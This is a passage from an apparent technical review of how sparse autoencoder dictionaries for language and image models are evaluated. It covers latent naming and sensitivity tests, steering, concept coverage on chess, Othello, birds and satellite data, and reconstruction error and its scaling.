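Another approach is to write new text from the name and see whether it activates the latent. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* at two layers in each of three models. Depending on the model and layer, the success rate was 16 to 38% with Neuronpedia's default names, 19 to 56% with names written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 27 to 58% with names from a model they had trained to write descriptions that activate the latent. One default name referred to coding syntax and web development. Text about HTML written from that name didn't activate the latent, but text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

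When such a test fails, either the name or the latent could be responsible. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing latents without using their names. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages on which a latent was active, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. In their sample from a dictionary of 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 latents had a naming score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts were rarely the problem, since human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

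Most of the latents did well, but the test left out many of the harder cases. To be included, latents had to be active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and stay active when the passages were shortened. These rules excluded 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size. The remaining latents had an average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents.

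*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity, or how often a latent stays active when a text is paraphrased. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, common latents nearly always stayed active. For latents active 0.5 to 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k, the number of latents active per token, rose from 32 to 128, but it barely changed with dictionary size. With a larger k, more latents have scores close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can make one of them inactive.

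The two studies disagree, possibly because of their tests. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in larger dictionaries and rose slightly when more latents were active per token. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before checking the latents, although the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct activations from single tokens. Paraphrasing can also penalise a latent that works correctly, since a latent for a particular word should be inactive when the paraphrase omits that word.

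### Steering as a check on a name

Researchers use steering to test whether a latent affects the model's output as its name suggests. They set the latent's strength to a chosen value while the model runs and observe how the output changes.

Templeton and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence for one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. They first noticed that it was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on typos in English prose, which showed that it didn't respond to typos in general. It was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. They concluded that it represented many kinds of code errors.

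Templeton and colleagues then steered the code error latent. When they gave the model bug-free code and set the latent to a large positive value, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they gave it faulty code and set the latent to a large negative value, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. With one version of the prompt, it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the exact wording. These effects are good evidence that the latent's direction influences how the model handles errors. They don't show that the latent covers every code error, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that many other latents represented different kinds. Steering can also push a latent far outside its normal range, so the effect may differ from what the latent does in ordinary text. For instance, they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent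 to ten times its observed maximum.

Latents with similar names can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents that both seem to stand for "green" and are active when a model answers a question about the color of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second turned out to concern the numerical codes programmers use for colors, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

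In a small preliminary test, Goel and colleagues made ten groups of similar-looking latents, each containing one that affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each latent most strongly. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later latents each one influenced. The passages that models usually use to write names are therefore a weak guide to what a latent does.

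### Why good names don't establish coverage

Naming tests start from the latents in a dictionary, so a concept without a latent can't lower the score. Suppose a model uses 10,000 concepts and a dictionary has 100 latents, each of which picks out a different concept and has a perfect name. The average naming score would be perfect, but 99% of the concepts would have no latent. Deleting every badly named latent from a dictionary would raise its average score without adding any concepts. Duplicate latents can also score well, since ten latents for commas could all have accurate names. Even dictionaries with random directions can get good naming scores, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

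A list of names can also make coverage look better than it is. Someone who searches the names for "brain sciences" will find a latent and may assume that the dictionary covers the subject, but that latent is inactive on most passages about it. To find missing concepts, researchers have to start from a list of concepts and look for latents that match them.

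## How many known concepts have a feature of their own?

Researchers have measured single-latent coverage, which is how many concepts have a latent of their own, using lists of place names, chemical elements, chess positions, bird markings and types of land cover.

### London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

To check whether their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had a latent for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues prompted the model with a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each latent responds to, and a person then decided whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the latent's main subject. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely counted, but one for physicists of that period "such as" Feynman didn't.

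Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary had a latent for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model has many more features than they had found, and that larger dictionaries might recover them.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A model that can list the boroughs must store the information somewhere, but it may not give each borough its own direction in the middle layer, which the dictionary was trained on. It might instead represent a borough as a combination of several broader features.

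The 60% could also be too low, because the search would miss a borough whose latent had only the sixth-strongest activation, or too high, because the search accepted latents based on their descriptions. As with "brain sciences", a description doesn't show how often the latent misses the concept.

### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also studied why some concepts get a latent and others don't. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings. They estimated how common each concept was by counting how often its name appeared as a separate word in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This overcounts some concepts, such as the element lead, whose name is also a common verb.

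Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and elements that it rarely mentioned did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having one was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live latents)

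A vegetable that comes up once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the dictionary with 12 million live latents but not in the one with 2.7 million. The chance of having a latent rises gradually around the threshold, forming an S-shaped curve when plotted against log frequency. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

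They suggested that this might be connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If the most common concepts get latents first during training, a dictionary with ten times as many live latents will reach concepts ten times rarer.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as the largest one had. Training compute would grow even faster, because it is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data must grow by the same factor as the latents, and compute would rise by a factor of nearly 7,000. This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries, all trained with the same method.

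It is also unclear whether a rare element lacks a latent because of the SAE's training data or the model's. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so the same words were rare in both. The element may have seldom appeared in the SAE's training data, in which case training the SAE on more text about it might help. Or the model may have barely learned the element, in which case there may be no feature to find.

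### Chess and Othello

Somebody has to judge whether a passage of ordinary text is about a concept, but a program can work out exactly which pieces are on which squares in a board game. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) took advantage of this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* by studying two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

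Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each model, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents. Their main list of concepts contained every combination of a piece and a square, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece (six for each player) and 64 squares, which gives 768 concepts. Othello has two kinds of disc and also 64 squares, which gives 128.

The first score, coverage, asks how well the best single latent detects each property. It counts latent i as "on" for an activation x if its strength is above a fraction t of the highest strength it ever reaches:

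φᵢ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · max fᵢ, and 0 otherwise

For each property g on the list G, the researchers found the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores over the list:

coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max F1(φᵢ, g)

A dictionary scores 1 if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

The second score, board reconstruction, lets latents work together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found all the latents that were right at least 95% of the time when they indicated a property g. Call this set H_g. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that g was true whenever any latent in H_g was on:

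P_g(x) = 1 if φᵢ(x) = 1 for at least one latent i in H_g, and 0 otherwise

They compared the predicted board P(x) with the real board b(x) at each of N positions and averaged the F1 scores:

reconstruction = (1/N) · Σₓ max F1(P(x), b(x))

Here the maximum is over the threshold t. Empty squares don't count in either score.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
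|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores any SAE achieved, so a game's two scores may come from different SAEs. An appendix to the paper lists lower scores for the same chess properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the chess figures are best treated as approximate.

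Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because many latents respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent is a reliable sign of the knight, but it is off when the knight is on f3 and the pawn is not on e4. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and to no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 score is only 0.18. Predicting a knight on f3 whenever at least one of the ten is active gives an F1 score of 1, even though the dictionary has no good single latent for "knight on f3".

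Board reconstruction therefore measures combined coverage. It combines latents by a simple rule and tests the result on separate games, but it doesn't limit the number of latents per property, so a high score may depend on lists of latents too long to be practical to read.

Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For "the player to move can give check", coverage was 0.54 and reconstruction was 0.27. One latent detected the property moderately well, but few latents reached the 95% precision that reconstruction requires.

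Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents had higher coverage and reconstruction scores than those with 4,096, although they looked no better on the usual measures, sparsity and the effect on the model's predictions.

### Is Othello coverage capped at 0.667?

The Othello coverage of 0.52 may be too low because of how the test software calculates it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused the software in *From States to Dynamics* and noticed that it averages over 192 properties, three for each square (the player's own disc, the opponent's disc and empty). It ignores the 64 empty-square properties but still counts them as zeros in the average, so even a perfect dictionary would get only 128/192, or 0.667.

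The formula that Karvonen and colleagues published has no such limit, because it divides by 128, the number of properties on their list. The limit can't apply to the probes, which scored 0.99, but it probably applies to the SAEs. Cao and colleagues tested many dictionaries, including some from the 2024 study, and kept the divisor of 192. Their highest coverage was about 0.5, close to the 0.52 from 2024. If the 2024 score came from dividing by 128, that dictionary would have scored only about 0.35 in the new test. So both studies divided by 192, unless the newer dictionaries happened to be much better.

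With the right divisor, the best SAE's score rises from 0.52 to 0.78, and the random-weight model's score rises from 0.27 to about 0.41. The best SAE would then have good latents for many more Othello properties than the table suggests, but would still be well behind the probes. The reconstruction scores don't use this divisor, and Cao and colleagues didn't examine the chess scores.

### Tests with human labels

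Zhang and colleagues tested a very simple concept, whether a token starts with a given letter. For each combination of 36 SAEs and 26 letters, they looked through the sets of tokens that the SAE distinguishes and found the one that best matched the letter. Only 5% of the 936 sets matched exactly. Another 55% contained nearly all the right tokens (a median of 97%) but were 2.7 times as large as they should have been. Such a set has a precision of about 36% and an F1 score of about 0.52. Many of the extra tokens had the letter near the start but not first. The SAEs had therefore learned something close to the human concept, but a strict test would count this as a failure.

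Other tests use image models, for which large collections of labelled photographs exist. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses 312 attributes of birds, such as beak shape and wing color, and 80 types of everyday object. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 latents and were trained on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, the researchers scored the best single latent and the best group of up to three latents that they could find. The groups scored higher than single latents but well below linear probes trained on the same labels.

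The researchers then checked whether the matched latents tracked the concepts. They used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as giving a bird a spotted breast, and recorded whether the matching latents switched on or off. For one design, TopK, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, but beyond a certain size their latents responded much less reliably to the edits. A latent can match a label because it detects something that usually appears alongside the concept. In one dictionary, the four images that most strongly activated the latent for "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball.

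In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compared directions instead of activations. They trained image classifiers that had to recognise human-labelled concepts as an intermediate step, which gave them one direction per concept. They then tried to rebuild each direction by summing a few directions from an SAE's dictionary. Their coverage score is the share of the concept directions, measured by squared length, that these sums reproduce. It therefore measures a form of combined coverage, and a concept can score well without having a latent of its own.

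### Why a coverage score needs a baseline

Rocchi and colleagues' scores show how misleading coverage can be by itself. For one model and the bird photographs, a trained SAE had a coverage of 0.25, while an SAE with random weights had 0.65. For another model and a larger set of photographs, the trained SAE scored 0.01 and the random one 0.87. Random directions point all over the space, so some combination of them will come close to almost any target. Other measures ranked the trained SAE above the random one. In the second case, for example, a linear formula predicted 77% of the variation in the concept scores from the trained SAE's latents, but only 27% from the random SAE's.

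Scores based on single latents can also be inflated. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, untrained SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that fits by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, two of the four designs did best on the bird attributes with only 256 or 512 latents.

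A latent may also score well on a concept because the input contains clues to it. In the chess study, one property was whether the player to move still had a queen. The best latent had an F1 score of 0.96 for the trained model and 0.93 for the model with random weights, so the high score alone is not good evidence that the dictionary had found a chess concept. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to clues in the text, such as the move number, since a queen is more likely to have left the board late in the game. For the positions of individual pieces, where the text contains fewer clues, the random model scored only 0.11.

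Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the output of AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers. They compared the latents with 159 classes from published maps, such as types of land cover, soil and terrain. They counted a class as covered if at least one latent could separate it from everything else with an AUROC of 0.60 or more. AUROC is the chance that a random example of the class gets a higher value than a random example of something else, so guessing gives 0.5. A latent with consistently lower values on a class could count too.

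| What they tested | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 original numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components (a standard way to recombine the 64 numbers) | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK SAE with fixed random directions | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

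The Matryoshka SAE covered 146 of the 159 classes, which is less impressive beside the other rows. The original numbers, which the SAE was supposed to make easier to understand, covered more. An untrained random dictionary covered 120, more than the SAE with an L1 penalty. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much.

The original numbers do well because this kind of coverage doesn't limit how many classes one number can count for. At the stricter threshold, a typical original number could pick out 12 of the 20 groups into which Benson and colleagues sorted the classes, so someone who saw it rise would have little idea which of the 12 was present. By contrast, 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's working latents picked out at most one group, though most of those picked out none.

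A latent can also reach the threshold while missing most of a class. If it is active on a share *p* of the class and never on anything else, its AUROC is 0.5 + *p*/2. This reaches 0.60 when *p* is 0.2, so a class can count as covered even though its latent is inactive on 80% of it. On a balanced sample, that latent's F1 score is only 0.33.

These results come from short summaries of satellite data, and a language model's activations may behave differently. But the same comparisons are possible for any dictionary. An untrained dictionary of the same size shows how much of a score is due to chance, the original activations show whether the dictionary improves on them, and linear probes show how much it could have found.

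### Who writes the list

A coverage score depends on the list of concepts tested as much as on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule implies that the same dictionary would do well on a list of capital cities and badly on a list of villages. A curve of coverage against frequency, like theirs, shows this difference, which a single percentage hides. They could draw the curve only because their concepts had distinctive one-word names. Nobody can count mentions of flattery or faulty reasoning by searching for a word, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for abstract concepts.

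A small change to the list of concepts can greatly change an SAE's score. Karvonen and colleagues left chess pieces on their starting squares out of their list, because these can often be guessed from how far the game has gone. They also trained an SAE on activations after the model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. That SAE had a reconstruction score of 0.01 on their list, but 0.52 when the list included pieces on their starting squares.

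The wording of the concepts matters too. Karvonen and colleagues described the board in terms of "my pieces" and "your pieces" because the chess model represents it that way, as the Othello model did in the earlier probing experiment.

A dictionary may lack features for some concepts because the model doesn't represent them. Karvonen and colleagues chose a second list of properties that matter for chess strategy, using their own knowledge of the game and earlier research. For a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, the best latent had an F1 score of 0.38. But a linear probe reached only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks as a direction. A low score for forks is therefore weaker evidence against the dictionary than a low score for the position of a knight, which probes can read almost perfectly.

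Human labels have their own problems. In the bird photographs, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds that were orange underneath, so they responded to the color but did not distinguish upperparts from underparts as the labels do. Some photographs of striped birds lacked the label for stripes, which counted against latents that had responded correctly. Purple underparts were so rare that they appeared in none of the four images with the strongest activations, a problem similar to the one with rare elements in Claude 3 Sonnet.

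No list can include a concept that people haven't thought of. In the satellite study, 80% of the Matryoshka SAE's working latents matched none of the 20 groups. Some may represent real properties of the land that the maps don't record, and others may represent nothing that a person would recognise. The coverage score is the same in either case.

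## How much of the model's activity does the dictionary leave out?

Reconstruction tests measure what the dictionary leaves out without relying on anyone's list of concepts. They compare the rebuilt activation with the original, or measure how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

### Explained variance and loss recovered

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define explained variance as

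explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

where Var is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in a vector. If the activations have a total variance of 100 and the errors have a total variance of 30, the dictionary explains 70%. An SAE that returned the average activation for every token would score 0.

Explained variance weights each part of the activation by its size, but the model may rely heavily on a small part. Researchers therefore also replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, run the later layers on the result, and measure the prediction loss. This loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The two measures can disagree. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token's activation was unusually easy to reconstruct, yet using the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more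 there than at other positions.

To put the increase in loss on a scale, many researchers report the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss with the whole activation set to zero. Cao and colleagues still used this formula in November 2026.

The formula can make serious damage look trivial. Suppose a model normally has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the reconstructions and to 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. But a loss of 12 is about what the model would get by guessing at random among 160,000 tokens. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction does much better. If the baseline were a crude substitute with a loss of 3.0 instead of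 zeros, the same SAE would recover only 80%.

An increase of 0.2 in loss may also matter more than it seems, because a model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows. If it takes ten times as much compute to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, then using the reconstructions makes the model perform only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Gao and colleagues proposed reporting how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as one running on the dictionary's reconstructions. When they put the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute figure is easier to interpret than loss recovered, but calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for similar models, and outside researchers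 often don't know this. It is also based on average loss, so it doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

Loss recovered is also a poor guide to the quality of individual latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of text. In one series, loss recovered rose only from 0.995 after 5 million tokens to 0.997 after 500 million. Meanwhile, the average naming score rose from 0.65 to 0.69, and feature absorption, in which narrow latents fire in place of broad ones on some inputs, became more common. These SAEs used 1,700 to 1,900 latents per token, so they could reconstruct activations well without having to find an efficient set of features.

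### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4, from about ten thousand latents up to 16 million, and fitted formulas to the share of variance left unexplained. When they trained each SAE to get the lowest error for a given amount of compute, the results followed

unexplained share ≈ 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives 24%. If it held far beyond the range they tested, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% unexplained. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible term, the error that would remain however much compute the SAE received.

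Gao and colleagues had doubts about this comparison, because a longer dictionary can lower the error just by offering more directions to choose from. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the number of latents *n* and the number active per token *k*:

unexplained share ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

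The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The irreducible second term depends only on *k*. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 512 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 27% |
| 16.8 million (extrapolated) | 30% | 19% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 20% | 16% |

With 32 active latents, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would be within 10 percentage points of the floor. The actual 16-million-latent dictionary was left out of the fit because training it to convergence was too expensive.

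The error floor is a property of the fitted curve, and nobody has shown that the error can't go lower. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would have no error and use one latent per token, though it would explain nothing. For this reason, Gao and colleagues at first expected no irreducible error term, but the formulas fitted much better with one. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error and benefited less from each increase in dictionary size.

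Results from other large dictionaries don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet may have left as much as 35% of the variance unexplained, and the later open dictionaries are much shorter. McDougall and colleagues report the raw increase in loss for their Gemma 3 dictionaries, which avoids the misleading zero baseline but can't be compared directly with the 10% figure for GPT-4. Longer dictionaries and more active latents both reduced the error. Replacing the residual stream increased the loss more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP layer, although the explained variance was similar. This makes sense because later layers still receive the rest of the stream when only one layer's output is replaced. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, is an open problem.

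### What the leftover looks like

The error on a token is a vector, x − x̂, so researchers can study it as they study activations. Suppose activations contain three perpendicular directions and the dictionary lacks the third. The error is then the activation's component in that direction, which a linear formula can calculate exactly from the activation. If the error came from latents switching on and off at the wrong times, a linear formula would predict it much less accurately.

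Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) applied this idea to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted linear formulas to 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The formulas predicted 15 to 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The formulas predicted the squared length of the error better, at 70 to 95%. A sum of nearly perpendicular features would produce this result, because each feature adds an amount to the squared length that depends mostly on its own strength.

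Shrinkage could explain only part of the result. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then divided the error into the part a linear formula can predict and the part it can't. As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance when the number of active latents was held fixed. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though they had fewer SAEs to compare there. Allowing more active latents also reduced it. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had high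 error on the same tokens.

The nonlinear part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Why some of the error remains

Some of the error probably comes from features too rare to have a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this would produce a smooth scaling law. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and the *i*th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α). An SAE with N latents does best by giving one latent to each of the N most common features. The remaining error depends on the total frequency of the other features, which falls in proportion to N^(−α). In a related result, Peng and colleagues prove that, under their form of the linear representation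 hypothesis, a dictionary approximately recovers more of the basic features as it grows, starting with the most common.

Experiments also support this. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general ones, and linear formulas could predict less of their error. That fits the idea that the general SAEs had used their latents for other subjects, although the uniform format of the medical text may have helped too. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. These SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the latents for the linear part had naming scores about 5 percentage points higher. Both differences suggest that the linear part contains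 more unlearned features, but neither is large.

However, a falling error doesn't prove that a dictionary is finding new features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE that could keep reducing its error by assigning more latents to one very common curved feature. With 100 million latents, it found only 3 million features. The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial curved features that varied in strength, as real ones probably do, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents.

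A model may store some information that doesn't suit a sparse sum, because it is present on nearly every token or has a form that a few directions can't express, such as a curve. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents tracked how far into the text a token was, and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Every token has a position, so under a sparsity limit, a latent that records position takes the place of one that could record something else. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that such frequently active latents persist and often reflect meaningful parts of the model's activity. Methods that eliminate them, such as the frequency penalty in the Gemma 3 dictionaries, could therefore move real information into the error. This kind of structure could also explain why the error falls when more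 latents are allowed to be active.

*Errors that the SAE introduces.* An SAE may have a latent for a feature but give it a slightly wrong direction or strength. To test how much of this error comes from the encoder, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each token, using the same number of latents as the encoder had. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A weak encoder therefore seems to explain little of the error that persists as dictionaries grow, though the search wasn't guaranteed to find the best combination, and the directions had been trained to work with the original encoder.

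Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces, including errors in its directions. They tested their method by making artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and adding known amounts of noise. Noise in the SAE's output appeared mainly as nonlinear error, while noise in the activations appeared mainly as linear error that didn't shrink as the dictionary grew. The method failed on activations made from random directions, so its estimates are reliable only if the model's real features are arranged much like the SAE's latents.

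Some of the missing activity may be noise, with no structure to learn. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random vectors of 768 numbers, as long as GPT-2 Small's activations. The error fell in proportion to n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) for the real activations. At the rate for random vectors, ten times as many latents remove only about 9% of the error, so a modest amount of noise would make the scaling curve flatten out as it does. But adding back the nonlinear error improved the model's predictions, which wouldn't happen if that error were only noise the model ignored. Reconstructions from earlier parts of Gemma 2 9B could also predict 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, so at least some of it has structure.

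Several of these causes probably contribute to the error together. The evidence that unlearned features contribute is strongest for the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow. Introduced errors and structure that doesn't suit a sparse sum are both plausible causes of the part that persists, but experiments so far can't cleanly separate them.

### Why the size of the error doesn't measure coverage

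A dictionary can lack many concepts and still have a small error. Suppose activations have a total variance of 100, and a feature perpendicular to all the others appears on one token in 100,000 with a strength of 5. It contributes about 5²/100,000, or 0.00025, to the total variance. A dictionary that lacked a thousand such features would lose only 0.25 percentage points of explained variance. Average loss is also insensitive to rare features. If losing one such feature raised the loss by 5 on every token where it appeared, the average would rise by only 0.00005. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs could explain most of the variance while recovering few of the features in a test on artificial data with known features.

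People may also be unable to understand what the dictionary has kept, even when the error is small. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by describing every latent with simple, automatically found patterns of tokens. They then ran the model with each latent's real strength replaced by the strength its patterns predicted. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone, but the substitution lost most of what the SAE's reconstruction had preserved. Better descriptions would presumably keep more of it.

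A large error can also occur when no concept is missing. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the SAE activated the right latents but returned d₁ + d₂ at half size, which produced a squared error equal to a quarter of the activation's squared length. A missing third feature, noise, or hundreds of small mistakes in strength could produce an equally large error.

To find out which concepts are missing, researchers have to examine the error's content as well as its size. They can look for tokens with unusually large errors, or train a second SAE on the error, as Engels and colleagues did. The second SAE's latents may represent concepts the first one missed, but they have to be named and tested like any others. In that experiment, the second SAE left more than half of the error's variance unexplained.

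## Can the tests tell whether the true features were found?

To find out whether a dictionary with good scores contains the true features, researchers make artificial activations from features they have chosen, train an SAE on those activations, and compare its latents with the chosen features. A real model's features are unknown, so researchers instead compare the trained dictionary with one that can't have learned them, such as one with random directions.

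### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published both kinds of test in February 2026, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. To make the artificial activations, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. Each activation was the sum of about 20 randomly chosen features, most with strengths fairly close to 1. In one version, all features were equally common. In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. The SAEs had ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

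When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Dictionaries with about the same explained variance therefore differed about fivefold in how many features they recovered.

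The recovered features were almost all common ones. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore do well on most of its input without learning most of the features. The result fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, although here the researchers knew that the missing features existed.

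This setting may be harder than a real model. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 20 features are present at strength 1, their overlaps with an absent feature add up to a random amount with a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. Out of nearly 3,200 absent features, about 40 would give a reading of 1 or more, twice the number of features present. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. If 100 features were present, the standard deviation would be about 0.2, and an absent feature would almost never reach 1.

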